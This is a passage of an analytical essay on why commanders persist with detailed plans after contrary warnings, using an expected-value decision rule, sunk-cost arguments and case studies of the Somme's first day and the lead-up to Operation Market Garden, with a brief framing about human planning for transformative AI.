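# Commitment to detailed military plans against contrary evidence, and what it implies for AI crisis planning

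## Sunk costs, warnings and good reasons to persist

Commanders have sometimes carried out an elaborate plan after receiving reports that its assumptions were wrong. Two well-known cases are remembered as examples of stubbornness. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, British infantry advanced on German trenches that a week of shelling had failed to destroy. In September 1944, in Operation Market Garden, Allied airborne troops dropped into the Netherlands to seize a chain of bridges, although Allied intelligence had reported German armour near the last one. But a commander can have good reasons to continue after bad news, and the failure of a plan does not show whether he had them.

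The same problem could affect planning for artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who work on AI risk want governments and companies to prepare for a crunch period, a short period of many important decisions just before or during the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Preparation would save time during the crunch, but it might also tie people to plans based on outdated assumptions.

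### What a plan rests on

A detailed plan makes sense only if certain assumptions about the enemy or the world are true. American military doctrine distinguishes these planning assumptions from facts. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011) reproduces the joint planning manual's definitions, in which a fact is something planners know, such as the verified position of enemy units, and an assumption is a supposition they treat as true because they lack the fact. Planners need assumptions because a commander who waited for every fact would never finish his estimate of the situation. Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planning staffs, says that an assumption should be logical, realistic and essential to the plan, and that if it might fail, the staff should have a branch plan, a variation worked out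 beforehand. Practice is often looser. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* complains that American leaders made recent decisions to go to war without discussing the assumptions behind them at all.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report from RAND, a research institute that works for the US Army, sets out a method for finding the dangerous assumptions in a plan. It calls an assumption important if an organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. Dewar's later book of the same title calls the important ones "load-bearing" and explains the method through a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, where good weather is one of the assumptions. A forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, an event or threshold that shows an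 assumption to be broken or dangerously weak. Phoning ahead for a patio table is a shaping action, which makes an assumption more likely to hold. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action, which prepares for an assumption's failure. In these terms, a bombardment before an attack is a very large shaping action, and a staff that has put enormous effort into it may come to treat its intended result as a fact.

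The more detailed a plan is, the more assumptions it depends on. If a plan needs ten independent things to go right, and each has a 95 per cent chance, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent. But an officer who checked them one at a time would find little to worry about. Planning also adds new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. Its plan then depends on equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable, neither of which was part of the original problem. Likewise, once planners tie the infantry's advance to a schedule of artillery fire, the attack depends on the infantry keeping to the schedule.

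A plan's assumptions can also go out of date. Biggs (2026), in *Military Stalemate and the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, cites the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's strategy for defeating France before turning to Russia. The plan assumed that Russia was weak, which was reasonable around 1905, just after Japan had beaten it, but Germany did not carry out the plan until 1914.

A warning is a report that bears on one of these assumptions. How much it should worry a commander depends on how heavily the plan relies on the assumption, and on how much more likely such a report is if the assumption is false than if it is true. A prisoner's story counts for little if the enemy could have planted it. Dewar and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty with signposts, which must be unambiguous and "not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead".

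### The decision rule

Suppose a commander has prepared an attack and a warning comes in. Let *p* be the chance of success given everything he now knows, *V* the value of success, *L* the loss from failure, *c* the cost he has still to pay, and *A* the value of the best alternative still open to him, such as postponing, attacking elsewhere or calling the operation off. He should continue if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > *A*

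This is the ordinary expected-value test. It is crude because it allows only two outcomes and measures lives, ground and time on a single scale, where zero is the situation on the day of the decision. It also leaves out the chance to stop later. If the plan has another decision point, a moment fixed in advance when the commander must confirm, change or stop it, continuing is worth more than the formula gives.

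The rule has no term for what the commander has already spent. A sunk cost is money, time, effort or lives already spent that no later choice can recover. In Biggs's example, an investor whose $100,000 of shares has fallen to $75,000 has a sunk cost of $25,000, because he can still sell the shares for the rest. In war, the clearest example is the lives already lost. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) defends the standard view in economics that only incremental costs should influence a decision. It describes two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket and the other paid twelve dollars. If sitting in the snow would be worse than the game would be good, both should stay at home, because the twelve dollars are gone either way.

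Suppose *p* = 0.7, *V* = 100, *L* = 60 and *c* = 10. The chance of success adds 70, the risk of failure subtracts 18 and the remaining cost subtracts 10, so continuing is worth 42. A patrol then reports that the enemy is stronger than the planners assumed, and such a report is three times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will succeed. The odds of success were 7 to 3 before the report. Dividing them by three gives 7 to 9, so *p* falls to 7/16, or about 0.44, and continuing is now worth 43.75 − 33.75 − 10 = 0.

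The commander cannot decide from that alone. If his staff has prepared an alternative worth 20, he should stop. If the only alternative is worth −20, perhaps because his troops are already in exposed positions and an ally's attack depends on theirs, he should go on. Two commanders who believe the same report equally could therefore be right to make opposite decisions.

The same rule can be used to work out how strong the evidence against a plan must be to justify stopping. Continuing and stopping are equally good when *p* equals (*A* + *L* + *c*)/(*V* + *L*). This break-even chance of success is 0.56 with the prepared alternative and 0.31 without it. If the chance starts at 0.7, a report justifies stopping with the alternative when it is about 1.8 times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will succeed. Without the alternative, it must be more than five times as likely. A commander with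 no alternative can therefore reasonably continue despite reports that should lead a commander who has one to stop.

Preparation alters both sides of the inequality. Suppose an attack costs 40, and the army has already spent 30 of it on digging, hauling and training. That 30 is sunk, but it leaves *c* at 10 instead of 40. If a warning had come before this work, going ahead would have been worth −30, which is worse than an alternative worth −20. If the same warning comes after the work, going ahead is worth 0, which is better than the alternative. The earlier spending changes the right choice by reducing the remaining cost. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recounts a similar point about animals, made by Dawkins and Carlisle in 1976, that parents favour older offspring because they need less further investment, regardless of how much the parents have already put in.

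People can exploit this bias. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who advised starting construction before opponents could organise, because by then there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". They call it irrational to give way to such an argument, but it can be rational, because a half-built plant that needs little more money may be worth finishing even if nobody should have started it. The executive was counting on the bias, but building early would also lower *c*.

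Preparing one plan thoroughly can also lower *A*, on the other side of the inequality, by using up the staff time, shells and trains that an alternative would have needed. An army in that position may be right to persist when the warning comes, yet have made a mistake months earlier by leaving itself no good alternative. In the example, suppose the warning appears in 60 per cent of the cases in which the plan would fail and 20 per cent of those in which it would succeed, which is the same ratio of three to one. It will then appear 32 per cent of the time, and each time the prepared alternative improves the result from 0 to 20. Before the campaign, the alternative was therefore worth preparing if that used up resources worth no more than 6.4 in the same units.

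### Arguments for counting what is already spent

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) challenge the standard view in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*. They argue that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let past spending affect a decision, because of the information it carries, reputation, and limits on money and time. The rule can account for all three without a new term. A general has a lower *A* if his ally will stop trusting him when he cancels, or if too little of the season is left to mount a different attack. Information changes the estimates of *p* and *c*, and can favour either continuing or stopping. In an earlier version of the argument, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, McAfee and his co-authors observe that a project still unfinished after heavy spending probably needs more than anyone had expected, but that greater investment usually also means success is closer. A failed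 assault might show that the wire is intact or that the defenders have run out of reserves, and the commander has to find out which.

In a related defence, *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely model a decision-maker who no longer remembers all the reasons for starting a project and treats the size of the past investment as a clue to how good those reasons were. The inference is sensible for an officer who inherits a plan and knows only that able people put a great deal into it. It is much less useful if the planners wrote down their assumptions, because the officer can then check the reasons themselves.

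A past choice may also be a reason to persist when the options were never clearly ranked. In a paper summarised by the business school IESE, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie propose that people often have incomplete preferences and that sticking to a choice gives them consistency and stability. An army that has picked one of two equally plausible landing beaches gains nothing by switching back and forth. This reason to persist weakens once a warning makes the chosen beach look plainly worse.

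Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. One might reasonably prefer that other people's sacrifices not be in vain, and a later success can redeem them. If so, the dead add to the value of success. The rule can account for this by raising *V*, but only victory redeems the sacrifices, so the commander must still multiply the added value by *p*. After the warning in the example, *V* would have to rise from 100 to about 146 before going on was as good as an alternative worth 20. A worse problem is that if every loss raises the value of winning, each failed attack strengthens the case for another, and the deaths in that attack raise the value again. Kelly's point may be sound as ethics, but a commander who uses it needs some limit on how much past losses can raise *V*.

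### Four explanations and the evidence for each

*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) describes a cycle in which people who have suffered a setback try to recover their losses by committing more to the same course. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing, whatever the cause. Four explanations can account for it, or for a simple refusal to change a plan, and more than one may apply in a single case.

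*Sunk-cost bias* is continuing a course of action because of what one has already spent on it rather than what it will still bring. Arkes and Blumer trace it to a wish not to appear wasteful. Biggs adds personal responsibility as a cause, which would make the officer who ordered the first attack the worst judge of the second. The bias can also distort belief. In one of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, people who had already invested in a project put its chance of success at 41%, compared with 34% among people who had not. In the worked example, raising *p* by seven points would add 11 to the apparent value of continuing.

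A historian could look for this bias in private papers where decision-makers argue from past losses, and in cases where a newcomer with the same information chose differently. Public speeches are weaker evidence. Arkes and Blumer quote two senators who defended a canal project by pointing to the money already spent on it, but concede that the senators may have had other motives and simply thought this argument the most persuasive. Persisting after large losses is not enough to show the bias either. Biggs calls trench warfare an almost too literal extension of the sunk cost fallacy, but by his own account each layer of digging made attack harder and defence easier. Staying put for that reason is not a fallacy, because it is a response to future losses rather than past ones.

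*Structural lock-in* is persistence caused by timetables, supplies, allies or the lack of a prepared alternative, whatever the decision-makers think. Its distinguishing sign is that people continue even though they believe the warning. The sunk-cost fallacy is also called the Concorde fallacy, but *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* reports that British officials privately thought the Anglo-French supersonic airliner a commercial disaster and that political and legal obstacles kept both governments from pulling out. Evidence of lock-in in military cases includes railway schedules, ammunition records, agreements with allies and orders showing how late a cancellation could still have reached the troops. It also matters whether anyone asked for an alternative and what the staff replied.

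*Discounted warning* means that people who receive a report against the plan reinterpret it, soften it or give it too little weight. In the worked example, suppose the commander thinks the patrol's report is only one and a half times as likely if the plan will fail as if it will succeed, when the true ratio is three. He will put *p* at 0.61 and the value of continuing at 27, and so reject an alternative worth 20 that he ought to take. Detecting this requires the report's original wording, the versions that went up the chain of command, their arrival times, and the estimates of success before and after the report. Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a page of training material for American officers, recommends that staff keep a running record in which they track and validate each assumption and, where possible, send it to higher headquarters for checking. Such a record would be almost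 as useful to a historian as to a commander. Doubting a report is not itself an error, so the doubt has to be judged against what the staff knew then about the source and how readily they accepted good news of the same quality.

*Justified persistence* is continuing after a warning because, on what was known then, continuing was still the best option. Unlike the other explanations, it involves judging whether the choice was right as well as explaining why it was made. It can overlap with lock-in, since the commander whose only alternative is worth −20 is trapped but also right to continue. To support this explanation, a historian would reconstruct all five quantities from papers written before the result, including records of the alternatives that staff officers evaluated and the opinions of competent people with no stake in the plan. The values must be those of the cause the commander served,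 because an attack that harms the cause can still help a general's career.

The outcome is a poor guide to whether a commander was right to persist, because a plan with a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten and a reckless one sometimes works. *A* is usually the hardest quantity to recover, since nobody carried out the alternative and the staff may never have studied it. If the papers allow both positive and negative values after a warning like the patrol's, they cannot show whether the commander should have stopped.

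## The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916

### How the plan grew

In December 1915 the Allied commanders met at Chantilly, the French headquarters north of Paris, to plan the following year. The French proposed that the Allies attack on the Russian, Italian and Franco-British fronts at the same time, and the British cabinet soon agreed to make its main effort in France. Sir Douglas Haig had just taken command of the British Expeditionary Force (BEF), the British army on the Western Front. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, told him to cooperate with the French as closely as possible, but added that his command was independent and that, beyond this cooperation, he was not under any Allied general's orders.

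Haig would have preferred to attack from Ypres, near the Belgian coast. But according to *Haig versus Rawlinson* (2006), a study of the battle for army officers, he gave way to General Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, and they chose the Somme only because their armies met there. In February 1916 the Germans attacked the French at Verdun. France had to cut its share of the Somme offensive, and it now needed the British to relieve the pressure. Haig's orders of 16 June listed relieving that pressure and inflicting losses as the operation's two purposes. The assumption of a large French contribution had failed months before the battle, which made the Allies more anxious to attack on time.

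Sir Henry Rawlinson, whose Fourth Army would make most of the British attack, favoured a method he called "bite and hold". The artillery would shatter a shallow strip of the German line, the infantry would take it, and the Germans would lose heavily trying to win it back. His first plan was to attack on a front of 20,000 yards to a depth of 1,000 to 2,000 yards. He had told Kitchener in 1915 that this method could not bring a decisive victory.

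Haig overruled Rawlinson's plan and doubled the distance to the first objective. *Haig versus Rawlinson* calls Rawlinson's defence of the plan muddled. By June Haig was also asking for cavalry to push through to the town of Bapaume, after which the army would turn and roll up the German line from the south. Rawlinson did little about this, and only one of the 61 paragraphs in his two plans for the battle dealt with the cavalry. As late as 27 June Sir Hubert Gough, who commanded the cavalry force, complained to Haig that he was unsure of his position and his objectives.

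Haig had suggested a "hurricane" bombardment of five or six hours, which might have preserved surprise, but Rawlinson insisted on five days and won the argument. The final plan therefore combined Haig's deep objectives with Rawlinson's slow bombardment. The two were poorly matched, because a deep attack had its best chance if it surprised the Germans, and a slow bombardment worked best against a shallow target.

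### The weight of the bombardment

The infantry could cross no man's land only if the shells had cut the barbed wire, wrecked the defenders' dugouts and silenced the German guns. Rawlinson had written that an attack would not succeed if the artillery could not crush and demoralise the enemy's infantry.

Rawlinson also had some idea of how much artillery fire an attack needed. In March 1915 he had commanded a corps under Haig at Neuve Chapelle, in northern France. The British guns concentrated on 2,000 yards of a single German trench line, destroyed much of it and cut the wire, and Rawlinson's men took their objectives within four hours. The next stage, an advance on the ridge beyond, failed. Haig had wanted it, but Rawlinson had largely declined to plan for it. The corps lost 7,500 men in three days, and Rawlinson told Kitchener that the losses would have been a quarter of that if the army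 had not tried to do too much.

The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson, whose 1992 book on Rawlinson supplies much of the evidence in *Haig versus Rawlinson*, compared bombardments by the weight of fire on each yard of German trench. Rawlinson's first plan for the Somme would have delivered more fire per yard than the bombardment at Neuve Chapelle. Doubling the depth of the attack gave the same guns more trench to bombard and halved the weight of fire per yard.

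Rawlinson's next big attack, on 14 July, provides a check on this. He had two-thirds as many guns as on 1 July and attacked one-eighteenth as much trench, which gave him 12 times as many guns per yard (2/3 ÷ 1/18). He shelled for three days, compared with seven before 1 July. If each gun fired the same weight of shell per day, each yard received 12 × 3/7, or about 5.1, times as much as before 1 July. Prior and Wilson put the weight of fire on 14 July at twice that of Neuve Chapelle, so the bombardment before 1 July delivered about 2/5.1, or 0.4, of the Neuve Chapelle weight. This is rough because the guns did not fire at a constant rate, but both methods suggest that each yard received roughly half of what had worked in 1915.

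Neuve Chapelle was probably too low a standard for 1916. In *Haig's Post War 'Rewards'*, a discussion on an internet forum about the war, Robert Dunlop points out that the Germans strengthened their trenches and wire after that battle, and the British then failed when they tried to repeat it. He adds that the narrow front at Neuve Chapelle allowed German guns on either side to help contain the attack. This is a good argument for the wide front of 1916, but not for the extra depth.

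Dunlop also doubts that the week of shelling decided the outcome. In his view the German machine guns could fire because the British artillery lifted, moving its fire from the front trenches to targets further back, just as the infantry set out. The two explanations can both be true, since heavier preparation would have left fewer machine-gun crews alive and better-timed fire would have kept the survivors underground. But *Haig versus Rawlinson* notes that the army did not commonly aim to suppress defenders at the moment of attack until 1917, so the plan had little else to stop the men in the dugouts if the dugouts survived the bombardment.

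Smoke, which had worked at Loos in September 1915, might have hidden the infantry, but the Fourth Army left its use to local commanders. The deeper objectives also took guns away from silencing the German artillery. Only 128 sixty-pounders and 40 notoriously inaccurate 4.7-inch guns were assigned to that task. On 1 July the Germans still had 598 field guns and 246 heavier ones.

### Reports from the front, 24 to 30 June

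The bombardment began on 24 June. Over the next week the British checked its effect by sending out patrols and raiding parties, questioning prisoners and observing from the air. A despatch by Haig in The Gazette describes a trench raid as a brief attack on one section of the enemy's line, usually by a small body of men at night. Men who reached the wire could see whether it had gaps, and men who got into a trench could look at the dugouts and bring back prisoners. A failed raid was informative too, although a staff officer could always blame the raiders for the failure.

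The public news was good. *The British Front*, an official report of 28 June, described patrols all along the front entering German trenches at many points and taking prisoners. But the report covered the whole British line, as far north as Ypres, and did not show the state of the wire in front of any particular battalion on the Somme.

Patrol reports differed from corps to corps. At the southern end, opposite Mametz and Montauban, XV and XIII Corps patrols reported that the shells had cut much of the wire and badly damaged the front trenches. In the centre, opposite Thiepval, Ovillers and La Boisselle, X and III Corps received mixed reports. Further north, opposite Serre and Beaumont-Hamel, VIII Corps had no success getting raiders into the German line. Beyond it, VII Corps of the neighbouring Third Army was preparing a diversionary attack at Gommecourt. Bad weather made aerial observation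 harder.

Haig knew about the trouble in VIII Corps but let it attack. In his diary for 30 June he wrote that the wire had never been so well cut, nor the artillery preparation so thorough. He had seen all the corps commanders and found them full of confidence. His only doubt was about VIII Corps, which had no experience of fighting in France and had not carried out one successful raid.

Haig gave too much weight to the generals' confidence. A corps commander who has spent months on a plan is likely to express confidence whether or not the wire is cut, so his confidence is weak evidence that it is. By contrast, a week of failed raids is much more likely if the wire and the garrison are intact. Inexperienced troops could also explain the failures, and Haig's remark about the corps's lack of experience suggests he favored that explanation, but inexperience was hardly a reason to expect the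 attack to succeed.

According to Prior and Wilson, the evidence available to Rawlinson by 30 June indicated that the British guns had failed to subdue the German artillery and that a considerable proportion of the dugouts remained intact. But he also had reason to think, wrongly, that the wire-cutting had generally succeeded, and his intelligence staff overestimated the damage to the trenches.

*Haig versus Rawlinson* concludes that Rawlinson attacked despite "knowing" about the guns and dugouts. That is a stronger claim than Prior and Wilson's, because a general can receive a report and give it little thought. In his diary for 30 June, Rawlinson was fairly confident of success, but only after heavy fighting, and he did not believe that the Germans would collapse. Neither he nor Haig shortened the objectives or took VIII Corps out of the attack.

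Some historians think that subordinates had learned to keep their doubts to themselves. The Fourth Army's *Tactical Notes*, a booklet issued in May, warned that criticism of superiors and their orders "will in the end recoil on the heads of the critics". *Haig versus Rawlinson* treats the line as a sign of over-controlling command. In towisuk's thread, a contributor who reproduced the original page argues that it was ordinary advice, because an officer who ran down his superiors in front of his men would undermine his authority over them.

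He is probably right about the sentence. Another contributor, citing the historian Martin Samuels, gives better evidence of the army's habits. When the Fourth Army asked its divisional commanders for comments during the battle, they were reluctant to point out mistakes, and a brigadier who did so was criticised for it. This happened after the battle had begun, so it cannot explain what happened in June. At the top of the army, at least, people did disagree openly. Rawlinson argued with Haig about the bombardment and won.

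### Why the date moved and the design did not

Haig had promised Joffre a joint attack in mid-1916, and Verdun made it hard to postpone. The French were attacking beside the British on the Somme, so neither army could change the date alone.

Yet heavy rain did delay the attack by two days from its planned date of 29 June. In the diary published as Linfoot (2016), a soldier waiting behind the front near Albert wrote that his unit's orders to parade for the lines at five o'clock were cancelled. An engineer told him that the attack was off for 48 hours "on account of the wet". The Fourth Army had about 500,000 men by then, and its headquarters could still halt them a day before the attack.

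So a delay was possible despite the timetable, although a short one for rain was the easiest kind to agree on. Everyone could see the weather, postponing for it implied no criticism of anybody's plan, and the army could resume with the same orders. By contrast, if Haig had shortened the objectives, the staffs would have had to redo the artillery programme, and leaving out VIII Corps would have exposed its neighbours to fire from the side.

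The programme was complicated because the artillery fired at fixed times. Farrell-Vinay's doctoral thesis, *Lethal Dialectic* (2024), follows British battle plans from headquarters down to battalions and shows how badly these times could fit the infantry's movements. In VIII Corps, the 4th Division planned for some of its troops to leave the German second line 135 minutes after the start, when the artillery would already be shelling a position 1,000 yards ahead of them. Farrell-Vinay thinks the gunners cared more about hitting trenches than about how far the infantry had to walk between them, and is not surprised that many units fell behind the shelling.

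Also in VIII Corps, engineers exploded a huge mine under Hawthorn Ridge at 7.20 am, ten minutes before the infantry attacked. The corps's heavy guns lifted off the German front line at the same time, which gave the defenders time to come up and man their weapons.

X Corps's April plan included a pause in which the corps could decide how to respond to what it found. The guns would shell the next German line for 30 minutes, and patrols would then go forward to assess it. If the patrols met resistance, the artillery would bombard the line again for a considerable time. The plan of 6 June dropped this pause and required both attacking divisions to build strongpoints on the intermediate line and link up with the corps on either side. Farrell-Vinay thinks it was unwise to send out patrols without artillery protection, so the corps may have had a sound reason for the change. But the new plan included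 no instructions for the artillery if the advance met resistance.

British staffs could write orders that allowed for changing conditions. Before Loos in 1915, the 47th Division planned for wind that would prevent the use of gas. Its orders said which divisions would attack and which would only feint, depending on the weather and on how the French were doing.

### The results

The infantry attacked at 7.30 a.m. on 1 July. By the end of the day the British had suffered 57,470 casualties, including 19,240 dead. The Germans had about 10,200 casualties, and the French, who attacked to the south, had 1,590.

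| Corps, north to south | Sector | Result on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| VII (Third Army) | Gommecourt | One division broke in but could not hold on |
| VIII | Serre, Beaumont-Hamel | No lasting gain |
| X | Thiepval | Took a major redoubt and lost it that night; kept a small foothold further south |
| III | Ovillers, La Boisselle | A small foothold near La Boisselle |
| XV | Fricourt, Mametz | Took Mametz; the Germans left Fricourt overnight |
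| XIII | Montauban | Took its objectives |

John Buchan's wartime history, *The Battle of the Somme*, estimated that the failure between Gommecourt and Thiepval made the breach eight miles narrower than the Allies had planned.

The attack generally went best where patrols had found the wire cut, and worst where VIII Corps had been unable to carry out a successful raid. The patrol reports were therefore worth acting on, though the south had other advantages, including French heavy guns nearby. Someone comparing the corps on the facts available by 30 June could have rated the southern sectors' chances above VIII Corps's.

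Historians disagree about whether Haig or Rawlinson did more damage. Prior and Wilson emphasise Haig's decision to spread the artillery's fire over deeper objectives. In an article quoted in towisuk's thread, Gary Sheffield blames Rawlinson's "rigid refusal to countenance anything but a limited 'bite and hold' approach" on the day. XIII Corps had broken through and faced little resistance, but Rawlinson refused its commander's request to go further. Another contributor notes that Sheffield's 2003 book on the Somme was less definite about the missed chance.

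If Sheffield is right, Rawlinson stuck to his plan despite good news as well as bad. News that the enemy is weaker than expected is also evidence against a planning assumption. The two criticisms are compatible, because Haig's objectives could have been too deep for the artillery as a whole while one corps in the south had a clear way forward.

Haig learned of the losses in stages. The National Library of Scotland's *Haig continues attrition despite casualty rate* reproduces his diary for 2 July, in which he put total casualties at over 40,000 and wrote that this "cannot be considered severe in view of numbers engaged". He thought the situation was much more favourable by nightfall than it had been at the start of the day.

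### Late plans and rigid plans

Farrell-Vinay's main complaint is that the BEF, with honourable exceptions, planned its battles of 1915 and 1916 so badly that by September 1916 only 27 per cent of the attacking battalions had written orders. Army commanders failed to set out overall plans. Corps were supposed to combine their divisions' plans, but did not coordinate them and caused a great deal of rewriting. The section of his thesis called "The Plans Were Late" lists causes of delay including inconsistent objectives, faulty maps and wrong boundaries between units. His account differs from the common picture of the Somme as a very detailed plan that nobody would alter.

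His examples from June 1916 support this. The 4th Division's references for the German third line did not match those in VIII Corps's plan, and he thinks the error could have denied troops essential support. One battalion of the 29th Division, also in VIII Corps, wrote its three-page plan on 30 June. In X Corps, the 36th Division submitted a plan in April that used map references wrongly and named a place that did not exist. Haig found it too complex, and the division had to rewrite it.

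Farrell-Vinay also blames rigidity, but he means the rigidity of the army's doctrine and habits. He describes a "doctrinal sclerosis" and says the army lacked any feedback that would let it even identify its problems. He treats the more detailed features of the plans, such as barrage maps, timetables and conditional orders, as improvements that officers introduced against regulations.

The evidence of mismatched and late documents is strong, because he sets dated papers side by side. The 27 per cent figure is less certain, since an order can be lost from an archive after a battalion has used it. He traces the failure to a belief that cavalry charges won battles and could not be planned, and holds Haig responsible for cutting essential planning elements from the army's doctrine. Poor planning alone does not prove this. He acknowledges that the BEF had also grown enormously in two years and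 had few trained staff officers, and either fact could on its own have produced late and inconsistent orders.

His study weakens the idea that too much planning caused the disaster. Haig's headquarters specified how many sandbags each man should carry, while some battalions were still waiting to learn what they were supposed to do. Late orders could also make a plan harder to change. A battalion that receives its orders on the last day has no time to compare them with what its patrols have seen, and its division has no time to respond if the two conflict.

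### The attack of 14 July

For nearly two weeks after 1 July, Rawlinson's corps made separate, poorly coordinated attacks in which the British suffered another 25,000 casualties. He then tried a different method on a shorter front in the south, using two corps for the main assault. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he had 1,000 guns, 311 of them heavy. After three days of shelling, the guns fired a final hurricane bombardment that lasted just five minutes. The infantry had to cross 1,500 yards of open ground, so Rawlinson had them form up in no man's land at night and attack at dawn.

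Haig objected because he thought the troops and staffs were too inexperienced, and wrote that such a move "would hardly be considered possible even in a peace manoeuvre". He also insisted on stronger fire against the German batteries, in case the Germans discovered the men in the dark. This time Rawlinson had the firm support of his corps commanders and went ahead. The shells cut the wire and suppressed the defenders, and the infantry took the German front line.

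The rest of the plan repeated the earlier mistake. Rawlinson now wanted three cavalry divisions to ride through to a distant line, which the British did not secure until 15 September. Most of the cavalry could not get across the wet ground and the trenches in time, and the Germans easily defeated those who did. The Fourth Army then went back to small attacks. Between 15 July and 14 September it made 41, using on average 5 per cent of the available force, and lost 82,000 men.

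After 1 July, Rawlinson designed a major attack in under two weeks, with fewer guns than before, and got it approved over his commander-in-chief's objections. This makes it hard to believe that the army's procedures had kept him from acting differently before then. But the disaster had given him a much stronger argument for a shallower infantry objective, and he no longer had to meet the date agreed with Joffre.

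### Why Haig and Rawlinson went ahead

Sunk-cost bias is the explanation with the least evidence. In his orders, Haig justified the attack by the need to help Verdun and inflict losses, not by the effort already spent. In his diary for 2 July, he compared the casualties with the size of the force, which may be callous but is not an argument that earlier deaths obliged him to go on. Months of preparation could have made him too optimistic about the wire, but so could the reports he received, several of which were themselves too optimistic.

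The shells fired since 24 June were a sunk cost, but the damage they had done gave Haig a legitimate reason to attack soon. If he waited, the Germans would repair their wire and trenches, and the guns would have to repeat much of the bombardment. This lowered the value of waiting, the alternative in the decision rule.

The explanation that commanders discounted warnings fits Haig best. He recorded the failed raids, weighed them against the assurances of confident generals and left the plan unchanged. The explanation may also fit Rawlinson, if he read the reports on dugouts and guns but disregarded them.

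There is also a case that Rawlinson was structurally locked in. *Haig versus Rawlinson* says that he believed Haig's objectives were unachievable and expected nothing useful from the cavalry, and continuing with a plan despite doubting it is the usual sign of lock-in. But the constraint was Haig's decision to overrule him, and Rawlinson had a choice about how hard to contest it. He had stopped pressing the point. By the evening of 30 June he had also lost the most useful remedy, which was to concentrate the bombardment on the first line. He could still shorten the infantry's objectives overnight, but a week of shells had already been spread over too much trench.

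Whether persistence was justified depends on the decision in question. There was a strong case for attacking in early July, because France was under heavy pressure and Haig could not know that Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, would stop attacking at Verdun on 11 July. Falkenhayn stopped because of Russian successes in Galicia as well as the Somme, so the British attack deserves only part of the credit. Waiting to prepare something like the attack of 14 July would have left the French exposed for two more weeks, with no guarantee of a better result.

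The depth of the objectives is much harder to defend. Neuve Chapelle had shown how effective concentrated artillery fire could be, and Rawlinson had proposed a shallower attack before most of the preparations began. Under that plan, Haig would have given up the chance of a breakthrough, for which he had prepared little. The British would still have attacked beside the French on the agreed date.

Given what Haig knew, sending in VIII Corps was probably a mistake. One possible reason to let it attack was that keeping it in its trenches, with its guns still firing, would have exposed the left of X Corps at Thiepval, where the 36th Division broke deep into the German line. But in his diary for 30 June, Haig mentioned only that he had doubts about the corps and that its commander was confident.

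## Operation Market Garden, September 1944

### Comet and the first decrypts

By late August 1944 the German armies in France were retreating rapidly. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery commanded the 21st Army Group, the British and Canadian armies at the northern end of the Allied line. He wanted the Allies to concentrate their supplies on a single thrust into northern Germany. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, gave the northern advance priority but would not halt the other advances. On 3 September, according to the RAF's official narrative, *Liberation of North West Europe*, Montgomery ordered the Second Army to cross the Lower Rhine near Arnhem and Wesel and then surround the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

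The first plan for the crossing was Operation Comet, approved on 4 September. The British 1st Airborne Division and a Polish parachute brigade would seize bridges over the Maas, the Waal and the Lower Rhine in the eastern Netherlands. The Second Army, under Lieutenant General Sir Miles Dempsey, would then drive north to join them. Ritchie (2024) points out in *Arnhem*, a study published by the British Ministry of Defence, that the ground was never promising, because the army would have to cross many rivers and keep to a few roads that the Germans could easily block. Montgomery's staff accepted this because of the plan's most important assumption, that the Germans in the Netherlands were too weak to exploit the terrain.

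It came into doubt almost at once. On 5 September Allied codebreakers read an order for the parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions that were not in action to move to the area of Venlo, Arnhem and 's-Hertogenbosch to rest and refit. A message decrypted the next day placed the 9th Division at Arnhem, along with the headquarters of II SS Panzer Corps, to which both divisions belonged. These messages were part of Ultra, the intelligence the Allies obtained by breaking the German Enigma cipher.

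Brigadier Edgar Williams ran intelligence for Montgomery. His staff's first response to the decrypts has not survived, but Ritchie infers from later papers that they were sceptical. They had two reasons. The retreat was so chaotic that an order to go to Arnhem did not prove that anyone had got there, and both divisions had only a fraction of their former strength after Normandy.

Other officers were more worried. To protect the secret of Ultra, headquarters attributed the news to prisoners and similar sources when passing it down. On 7 September the 1st Airborne Division's intelligence staff wrote that a broken panzer division had gone north of Arnhem to refit, perhaps with 50 tanks. They thought the equivalent of a German division might be waiting in the operation area. Dutch resistance members reported troops moving into barracks and schools around Arnhem. Dempsey wrote in his diary that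 the enemy seemed likely to do all he could to hold Arnhem and Nijmegen, and he proposed crossing the Rhine at Wesel, further south.

Montgomery would not give up Arnhem. The British Chiefs of Staff supported him because an advance there might cut the supply routes to the launching areas of the V-2, a rocket that had first hit London on 8 September. Montgomery and Dempsey agreed to use three airborne divisions instead of one. On 10 September Eisenhower met Montgomery in Brussels and endorsed the larger plan. The airborne half was called Market and the ground advance Garden.

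The switch from Comet to Market was abrupt. *Cancelled Airborne Operations prior to "Market Garden"* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Otway's official history of the British airborne forces, which says that Comet's troops were due to take off at 6 a.m. on 10 September and that senior officers learned of the cancellation at 2 a.m. The division's war diary gives the time of the cancellation as 3.40 p.m. Otway says the divisional commander and his staff were already working on Market by three that afternoon.

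### Adaptation or escalation

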